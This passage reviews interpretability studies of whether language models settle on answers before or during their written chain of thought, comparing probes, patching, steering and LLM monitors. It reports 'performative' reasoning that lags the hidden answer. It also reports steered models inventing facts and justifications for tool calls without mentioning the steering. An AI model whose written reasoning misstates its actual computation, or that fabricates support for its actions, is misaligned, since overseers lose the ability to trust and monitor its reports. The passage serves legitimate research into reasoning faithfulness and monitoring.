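The results were also much weaker in gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering along w flipped barely more answers than steering along random vectors.

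### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

Boppana and colleagues looked for early answers in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained their attention probe on the models' partial reasoning texts for questions from MMLU-Redux, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects that mostly test recall. They then applied the probe to other MMLU-Redux questions and, without further training, to the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

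They compared the probe at each point with a forced answer and with a monitor, a separate language model. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were far more accurate than the monitor from the start. In one example, R1 has to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gives option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning begins, and its prediction stays steady throughout, while the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started low and improved together.

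They quantified the contrast by measuring how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's over the course of the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the text and the hidden states gain information about the answer at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much smaller in that model.

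Some of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Its low early accuracy therefore shows that no preference had yet appeared in the text. A reader allowed to solve the questions could often have predicted R1's answers to easy ones from the questions alone.

Better evidence that difficulty matters comes from smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Boppana and colleagues gave these models the same MMLU-Redux questions and averaged the probe's accuracy over the whole reasoning text. Accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself, with 671 billion. The questions and the number of options were the same, so the difference lies in the models or in how well the probes trained.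 Probe training may be the cause, because the probes failed at most layers in the 14- and 32-billion models. Such a probe can still work on a small model. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used an attention probe to read Qwen3-8B's final answer on MMLU questions.

### Backtracking and early stopping

If a model writes "wait, that's wrong" while its answer stays the same, the text doesn't reflect real doubt. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the MMLU-Redux texts in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. About 41% of R1's texts qualified. These contained 0.020 changes of course per paragraph, such as backtracking or reconsidering, compared with 0.045 in the other texts. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b was similar. They write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in texts with large shifts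 in the probe's prediction, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that.

Reconsiderations in the text also don't reliably mark when the prediction shifts. In R1's MMLU-Redux texts, they were twice as common in the ten paragraphs after a jump in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the reconsideration tended to come before the jump. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window.

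The probe can also be used to stop the reasoning early. Once its confidence passes a threshold, the program returns the option the probe rates most likely, without forcing the model to answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". In the body of the paper, a threshold of 95% saves 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and keeps 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saves 50% of the tokens and also keeps 97% of the accuracy.

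In their online summary, Boppana and colleagues report a more cautious setting for GPQA-Diamond that saves 33% with no loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, the savings are 61% on MMLU-Redux, with 95% of the accuracy kept, and 26% on GPQA-Diamond, with 98% kept. These are good results for a probe that was never trained on GPQA-Diamond. But the method works only where the possible answers are fixed in advance, because the probe can only choose among those answers.

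### Sums that a model works out as it writes

The clearest evidence against early answers comes from arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the solution:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

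The models solved nearly all of these problems. Because every solution has the same layout, Kudo and colleagues could train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value, a single digit. The test problems contained no sums from the training problems, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing that 2 + 3 makes 5.

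The best probe anywhere in the problem statement predicted the final answer, A, correctly in only 18–26% of cases. In five of the nine models it was right exactly 17.8% of the time, which suggests that it always predicted the most common digit. For B, which takes one addition to compute, the best probes reached 29–67%. Once the models were writing, accuracy rose to 93–100% for both variables, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. When the problem gave a value outright, as in "B = 2", a probe could read it from the statement every time.

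Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. They swapped in states from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model then gave that problem's answer. Qwen2.5-7B often did so when the swap was in the written solution, but rarely when it was in the problem statement.

During these swaps, however, they kept the written text fixed. By the last step it already contained "A = 1 + 5", so the model could finish the sum without using the problem statement, regardless of what it had computed earlier. The test on the intermediate value B is more informative. Just before the model wrote "B = 5", swapping the hidden states of "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement had almost no effect, but swapping those of its copy in the solution had an effect. The model was apparently adding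 the numbers it had just copied. In model families other than Qwen, swapping the states in the problem statement had a weak effect.

The worked examples prescribe every step, so a model that follows them gains little by adding the numbers sooner. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation, at least in their controlled setting. The results support this for sums in a fixed layout, but they are weak evidence about models whose reasoning steps are not prescribed.

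### A horizon of one or two steps

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, covered more ground with twelve tasks, from common-sense questions to logic puzzles. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a single token's state through two small trained matrices and then through the model's own output matrix L:

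P = softmax(GeLU(hA)B L)

GeLU is a simple nonlinear function. The matrix A shrinks the state to 256 numbers and B expands it again, which limits how much the probe can learn by itself. For each task, P gives a probability for each possible final answer.

In the Parity task, the model goes through a sequence, counting how often a given digit occurs, and has to say whether the total is even or odd. With one digit left to check, Tele-Lens gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Immediately after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues call this a myopic horizon, meaning that on tasks that need explicit steps, the precise answer becomes readable only one or two steps before the reasoning ends.

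On common-sense questions and MMLU, Tele-Lens did find a signal of the answer within the first few tokens. On almost every task, though, this early reading was less accurate than the answers the same model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore describe it as a rough impression of the answer, without a worked-out plan.

The early impression can still help decide when to skip reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-32B wrote five tokens, and its reasoning was switched off if Tele-Lens was already confident. The model then skipped the reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but the model skipped reasoning on an average of 2.8% of questions across the tasks.

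The short horizon may come partly from the probe. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time. Linear probes that did the same failed on R1's texts, where an attention probe succeeded. On easier tasks, the answer could be present in earlier tokens but not in the current one. This matters less for Parity, because the models also score close to chance when they have to answer immediately.

### What determines how early an answer appears?

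Much of the disagreement disappears when the tasks are sorted by whether the model can do them without writing out its reasoning. Kudo and colleagues make this point about an earlier version of Cox and colleagues' work. They note that a model can judge a sentence about sports from what it already knows but has to work through an ordering puzzle, where the probe performed poorly.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) provides a useful check because its method involves no training on answers. It uses lenses, which convert a middle layer's hidden state into words roughly as the model's last layer would. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, the correct answer was already the top word before any reasoning for 89–92% of questions that required only retrieval and 39–63% of questions with several linked steps. Wrong alternatives ranked first at most 5% of the time. Ordering puzzles were again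 the exception, since their answers appeared only when the model wrote its last reasoning steps.

That result favours the explanation Cox and colleagues gave for their puzzles, because a lens doesn't depend on a direction averaged over many questions. Zahedi and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right and that have single-token answers, so the percentages for ordinary questions would probably be lower. But their results also show that "one step ahead" is too strict as a general rule, because a model can sometimes take two linked steps within its layers before it writes anything. Similarly, the models Kudo and colleagues tested had sometimes added 2 and 3 by the end of the problem statement.

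Having few possible answers is not enough to make the answer appear early. Parity has only two, yet the answer can't be read until the end, and GPQA-Diamond has four options, the same number as MMLU-Redux. A fixed set of answers makes the probe possible, since a classifier needs a list of labels. Most of the evidence for early answers therefore comes from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and we can infer little from it about how early a model settles on something like the argument of an essay.

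Predicting whether a model will succeed is different from reading its answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that after four reasoning tokens, a probe could predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem with an AUC of 0.84. Half of the problems were easy, and the model solved 85% of them. The other half were hard, and it solved 32%. A predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would reach an AUC of about 0.77. Most of the signal could therefore be the difficulty of the question, which a hidden state can encode without containing any answer.

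### Carrying a result back to a prompt without reasoning

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to find the answer, it may not need the text afterwards. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems by patching the hidden state of one reasoning token into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. Some of these states made the model answer correctly, even when the reasoning they came from had ended in a wrong answer.

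Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the test to 25 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, they patched in the states of the reasoning one at a time and sorted them by whether the model then answered correctly. On average 17% of the states succeeded in Llama and 28% in Qwen. They averaged the successful states (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻), and combined the two averages into a direction for that question:

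d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt turned along the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt turned along the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

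With its own direction, each model wrote about 19 tokens per question, where full reasoning took 197 in Llama and 245 in Qwen.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answer to sort the states, so the direction can carry that answer, and the 85% doesn't mean that the model had found 85% of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, a state that pushes any prompt towards "yes" counts as successful whenever "yes" is correct. Turning the prompt's state towards the failed average cut accuracy to 9% and 16%, which fits this explanation, since a push towards wrong options would do the same.

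The results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers, are harder to explain this way. Llama got 9% of these right when it answered directly and 85% with full reasoning. With the directions, it roughly matched the 85% while writing only brief calculations, using 39 tokens instead of 179. A single hidden state can apparently set the model on the right calculation, making much of the usual text unnecessary.

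But each direction came from reasoning that the model had already written. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a predictor to produce the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers. Their experiment provides no evidence that the direction was available before the model started writing.

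## Does a readable answer show that the model has decided?

A decodable answer is *present* in the hidden state, but the model may not *use* it, in which case changing that information would not change the output. Even if the model does use it, the answer may not be *settled*, because the next few sentences could still lead to a different one.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of a model not using information present in its hidden states. As Gemma-2-9B-Instruct worked through strings of nested brackets, a linear probe recovered the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. However, the reasoning steps seem to state the number of open brackets, so the probe may have recovered a number that was already in the text. The score of exactly zero could also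 partly reflect badly formatted answers.

Whether a model has decided depends on what it will write next, so a single hidden state can't establish it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) provides evidence that a language model is often one token away from a very different final answer. A probe could predict the answer correctly just before such a token, even though the answer could still change. A model may also keep reasoning long after its answer has stopped changing. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In 84–89% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it proposed that answer 5–9 times before it stopped.

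*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they need, using refusals as an example. A probe that predicts refusals from one layer's hidden state doesn't show that this state causes them, because something encoded in an earlier layer could affect both. Researchers can rule this out by changing the state and checking whether the refusals change, but only for the kinds of change and prompt they test.

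### Has the probe just memorized its labels?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a standard test of the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Memorization also works on new sentences, because the same words occur in them. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

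| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorizing.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the test because the control task is unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probe reads a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

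Control tasks are also harder to use for commitments. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. A final answer belongs to a whole text, and the test questions are new, so memorizing words helps a probe less. The greater danger is that the probe relies on a shortcut. For example, it might detect how far the reasoning has progressed and predict the most common label at that point.

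Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut by shuffling the labels in a way that preserves the shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict which reasoning states would produce the correct answer when patched into a prompt without reasoning. The success rate varies with the state's position, so they shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

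### The final answer or the next name?

A probe can pass these tests and still detect something other than the final answer. Suppose a model has to work out which of five people has a key, and writes, "It can't be Ben, who was away, so it must be Ada." Just before each name, the hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name. Since "Ada" is also the final answer, a probe that detects only the next name would appear to detect the answer just before "Ada".

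Han and colleagues separate the two signals by training two probes on the same hidden states. One predicts the candidate the model is about to name (M, the imminent mention), and the other predicts the final answer (F). They read the hidden states at the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and use only texts where it hasn't yet named the right one, so M and F always differ. They call the method emission-controlled dual-target probing, where "emission" means writing the name.

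Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the facts, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. Han and colleagues used only the texts that ended in a correct answer.

The probe gives each candidate k a score

s_k = (Ux)·(Va_k)

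where x is the normalized hidden state and a_k is the model's own vector for the candidate. The trained matrices U and V shrink each vector to four numbers, which limits how much the probe can memorize. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

The two probes need different baselines, which Han and colleagues call nulls. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds with probability 1/K. The imminent mention is never the correct answer here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would already succeed with probability 1/(K − 1). With five candidates, these are 0.20 and 0.25. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own null, averaged over the puzzles:

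gap = [accuracy(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The published figure is 0.696, and the table shows the other settings. The accuracies are medians over three training runs, so the gaps can differ slightly from the differences between the listed accuracies.

| Model and task | Texts | Next mention (null) | Final answer (null) | Gap |
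|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The logical deduction puzzles, which come from a public benchmark, provide weaker evidence. Only 61 texts met the strict condition, so their row includes positions after the model had named the right answer.

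The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B's DecisionDepth texts, the probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy had fallen back to 39%.

Such a probe would be useless for stopping the reasoning early, but DecisionDepth may be a task with no early answer to find. Readout of the answer was at chance at the end of the prompt and halfway through the reasoning, much as in the arithmetic and parity tasks of the previous section. Han and colleagues also trained the two probes separately. Their result shows that the competing signal is very strong, but not that an ordinary answer probe would output "Ben" just before that name.

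### Could the probe have missed the final answer?

The hidden states in the table come from layer 32, the last layer in both models. This layer is used to predict the next token, so we would expect the next name to be readable there. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test at earlier layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At layer 16, neither the next mention nor the final answer was readable. At layers 20, 24 and 28, the next mention was readable with 91%, 95% and 97% accuracy, while accuracy for the final answer stayed at 20–21%. The next name is therefore present well before the last layer in Qwen3.5-4B, but they did not run this check on Llama.

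A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe is too weak to detect it. To check this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state at different strengths and retrained the probe.

| Strength of the planted answer | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| Nothing planted | 0.221 | 0.240 |

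The natural signal is weaker than a planted one of strength 0.03 in Qwen3.5-4B, and falls between planted strengths of 0.03 and 0.1 in Llama. This comparison assumes that the model would store its answer in the same direction as the planted vector. If it doesn't, the probe could miss a strong signal. On logical deduction, the probe didn't detect the planted answer even at a strength of 0.1, so the low score for the final answer there means little.

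Planted signals can also show that a test doesn't work before anyone interprets its results. Han and colleagues used a probe to look for Qwen3.5-4B's answers to MMLU questions in its hidden states at the end of the prompt. In their first attempt, the probe couldn't find even a planted answer, so they discarded the result. They then planted a fixed code for each option's position instead, and the probe recovered it 88% of the time at a strength of 0.1. On the unaltered states, the probe was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for always choosing the most common position.

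Han and colleagues tested whether larger probes could find what a small one misses. They trained four probes on DecisionDepth states from before the reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million weights. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30% for the smallest probe to 96% for the largest. On new puzzles it stayed between 16% and 19%, with chance at about 18%, so the extra capacity went into memorizing the training puzzles. They didn't repeat this test at the positions just before a wrong candidate's name, where the main result comes from.

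### A model whose final answer is easier to read

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on four-option MMLU questions and trained attention probes, like those of Boppana and colleagues, on all the reasoning so far. M was now the first option letter in the next 64 tokens, and F was the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. They tested every point in the reasoning where M and F differed, on 467 new questions, using rules they had fixed before generating the data.

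The probes could read both targets, but they read the final answer much better. At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline, the most common letter, by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its own baseline by 63 points. At layer 31, the margins were 17 and 58 points.

The final answer was also readable before the model had mentioned any option, with a margin of 40 points over the baseline. Repeating the last letter in the text beats the baseline by only 18 points, so the probe wasn't just doing that. It also wasn't solving the questions itself, because on the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, it chose the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. These checks weren't planned in advance, but they make it hard to argue that the probe was only reading the next letter.

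The sizes of the two margins are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a text while the next letter keeps changing. A predictor that knew the best single letter for each question would always be right about the final answer, but would be right about the next letter only 58% of the time.

### Why did the order reverse?

Han and colleagues can't say, because the two experiments differ in the model, the task, the prompt, the positions, the probe and the use of reasoning mode. They tried to separate some of these factors by running two models on both tasks under the second experiment's rules. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention failed to train, and for Qwen3.5-4B only 2 of 12 improved on their own training data. A probe that has learned nothing can't show that the information is missing, so they computed no accuracies for that task.

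The attempt suggests that the model alone isn't the cause. Qwen3.5-4B, which had the largest emission gap on DecisionDepth, also had a more readable final answer at layer 19 on MMLU. The result is exploratory because Han and colleagues relaxed one of their checks after it failed.

A further run by Han and colleagues suggests that the MMLU and DecisionDepth results differ because of the positions or the probe rather than the task, even though many MMLU answers come from recall and DecisionDepth answers have to be worked out. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also on multiple-choice questions, just before it first mentioned an option other than its final answer. The probe, which covered only the last 64 tokens, predicted the next option with 79% accuracy and the final one with 30%, much as on DecisionDepth.

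They don't count this run as evidence because it failed a shuffled-label check. The probe for the next option still scored 43% with shuffled labels, where chance was 33%. Models tend to go through the options in order, so a probe can partly guess which comes next without information about the particular question. If 43% is used as the baseline, the gap is still 0.33.

Being able to read a final answer from Qwen3-8B's hidden states doesn't show that the model had settled on it. To find out, one would have to sample many continuations from the same point and count how often they end in that answer.

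### Swapping one state for another

Activation patching, which Kudo and colleagues applied to arithmetic, directly tests whether a model uses a hidden state. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the idea to language models in a study of gender bias.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that the direction of a swap determines what it tests. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the state it replaces was *necessary* to keep the right answer.

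Han and colleagues took the layer-20 state from just before one candidate's name in a DecisionDepth text by Qwen3.5-4B and inserted it just before another candidate's name in the same text. The model then wrote the first candidate's name in 70% of 397 cases, compared with 9% when the inserted state came from a random position in the text. When the state came from a different mention of the same candidate, the model still wrote that candidate's name in 98% of cases.

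The final answer changed in 0.5% of the texts after a swap and in 0.3% without one. The model therefore uses the signal for the next name, but in these puzzles the signal isn't a commitment to the answer. Han and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they hadn't decided beforehand how small a change would count as no change. They also point out that the effect on the next name is close to inevitable, because the full state just before a name must contain the information that later layers need to write it.

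A swap within one text is also a fairly easy test. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a harder one, in which the state must redirect the answer in a matched prompt that requires a different computation.

Han and colleagues first tried steering, pushing the layer-20 state in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. To check the method, they applied it where the model was about to write its final answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. Because the push had no effect even there, the experiment can't show whether the model uses the signal earlier. It is therefore not evidence against the steering results of Cox and colleagues, who did change answers, or evidence that the final answer is independent of what the probe reads.

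### Does the model need what the probe reads?

Successful steering isn't enough to show that the model has decided, because a direction can predict an answer, and steering along it can change that answer, even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Suppose a state has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The state is (1, 0) when the answer is "yes" and (−1, 0) when it is "no". The second number is always 0, so later layers get no information about the answer from this state.

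The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) nevertheless separates the two cases perfectly, with scores of 0.71 and −0.71. If we now raise the score of the "no" state to 0.71 by adding a multiple of v, we get

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The push has changed the second number from 0 to 1. This activates a pathway that the model wasn't using, so the output can change. Makelov and colleagues found directions that do this inside feed-forward layers, and they argue that directions in the hidden state itself are less likely to.

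The confidence study by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues also shows that a vector that can steer a model's behaviour may not represent what usually causes that behaviour. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings. Adding this vector made the model 22–34 percentage points less likely to continue with a word such as "wait", and subtracting it made this 36–42 points more likely. But the ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped, with a correlation of 0.15 where the highest possible value was 0.59, so the steering result doesn't show that confidence is what usually makes the model stop.

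A natural remedy is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour changes. If w is the direction scaled to length 1, the state becomes

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed this into a test of what information a model needs in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a probe, removed what it had found, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat the base rate. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, removing detailed part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while the random control cut it to 56%. A linear probe could also detect with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with a base rate of 59%. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%, so the last layer contained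 it but the model didn't need it there.

Many studies remove only one direction, and Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this is not enough to remove the information. Suppose a state stores the same number twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, even though the state still contains y in both cases.

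Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained to track parity, combine permutations or count nested brackets. After one direction was removed, a new probe was typically as accurate as before. On the first two tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Removing directions repeatedly eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing as many random directions eliminated at most 4%. The networks therefore depended on information that had seemed unnecessary when only one direction was removed.

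Repeated removal erases only what a linear probe can find. In one run on a small network, removing 23 directions reduced a new linear probe to chance, but the network still solved the task. In larger models, the removal often doesn't finish. Jiang's budget of 256 directions was enough in only 4 of 16 runs on models with 130 to 160 million parameters.

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the parts of it that contribute most to the probe's prediction may differ from those that most affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed set. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with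 the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The differences were smaller when features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, with 12% of answers changing for the shared features, 9% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The shared features also have some built-in advantage, because by definition the answer is sensitive to them.

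None of these removal experiments covers an answer that a model settles on during a long chain of thought, where the test would be harder. If researchers remove an answer from one token's state, the model can recover it from earlier tokens or from the text it has already written, so a small effect would be weak evidence that the model had not been using that state.

### What a commitment probe should report

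- What the label is, how the researchers obtained it, and the base rate.
- How well a probe of the same kind predicts the next candidate the model will name, at the same positions and with its own null.
- The score at points where the model has not yet named any candidate.
- The score with shuffled labels, where the shuffling preserves obvious shortcuts such as position in the text.
- For a negative result, evidence that the probe trained properly and can find a planted answer at several strengths.
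- For a claim that the model uses the information, an intervention that demonstrably works where it should. If the intervention is a removal, also the accuracy of a new probe afterwards and the effect of removing equally many random directions.
- For a claim that the model has settled, how often it keeps the answer when it continues several times from the same point.

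## Can probes read plans and choices other than a final answer?

The probes so far mostly predicted an answer from a short list. Language models also choose whether to call a tool, which of two sources to follow and what happens next in a story. These choices are often predictable from the text alone. For example, if a user asks for tomorrow's weather and a weather service is available, the model will probably call it. A fair test therefore compares the probe with both a base rate and a *text-only predictor*, which gets the same text as the model but no hidden states. Most of the studies below don't include a text-only predictor.

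### Calling a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, each prompt lists the available tools, and the model should call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools can't help. The second, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes requests that fit an available tool with requests that fit none.

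Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC dropped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The drop may not reflect a weaker commitment to the choice, because each probe reads a single token, and Boppana and colleagues found that no single token's state carries the answer throughout a reasoning text.

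The first and last readings agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the model changed its decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not train a text-only predictor, which could do well here. On BFCL, it would mostly have to judge whether the tools fit the request.

They then averaged the states from just before the reasoning, separately for calls and non-calls, and steered the models with the difference. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each cell.

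| Model | Benchmark | Calls removed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls. But the push continued while the model wrote its reasoning and decision, as in the experiments of Cox and colleagues, so it could have acted at any of those tokens. With reasoning switched off, the same push changed only 18–29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, which suggests that much of the effect builds up during the reasoning.

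The decisions that changed also seem to have been the less clear-cut ones. In all eight cells of the table, the models' reasoning before any steering was longer for the examples that flipped than for those that did not. For added calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, it averaged 420 tokens for examples that flipped and 158 for the others.

### How the reasoning justifies a changed decision

In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responds that it can't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it writes that the tool only adjusts the volume, then that the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

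GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category in 58 cases where steering added a tool call to Qwen3-4B's response on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, parameter values or user wishes. In the other five, the response mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument.

When steering removed a call, the judges agreed on 27 cases and found no invented support in any of them. The most common change, in 18 cases, was more hedging and re-evaluation. The contrast arises because a model steered into a call that the request doesn't support has to make up parameter values, while a model steered away from a call has nothing to make up. The experiment shows that written reasoning can adapt to steering without mentioning it, but not that the reasoning was already a rationalization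 before steering.

### Following one of two conflicting documents

A model that answers from supplied documents is sometimes given two that disagree. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland gained independence. The model usually chose one answer and stated it as fact. It acknowledged the conflict in 11% of a sample of 1,443 responses.

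Subtracting the average hidden state for answers taken from Document 1 from the average for answers taken from Document 2 gives a direction. At layer 13, this direction separated the two kinds of answer on new questions with an AUC of 0.994, and it did about equally well with the document order swapped. A direction found the same way in Gemma 3 1B reached an AUC of 0.98.

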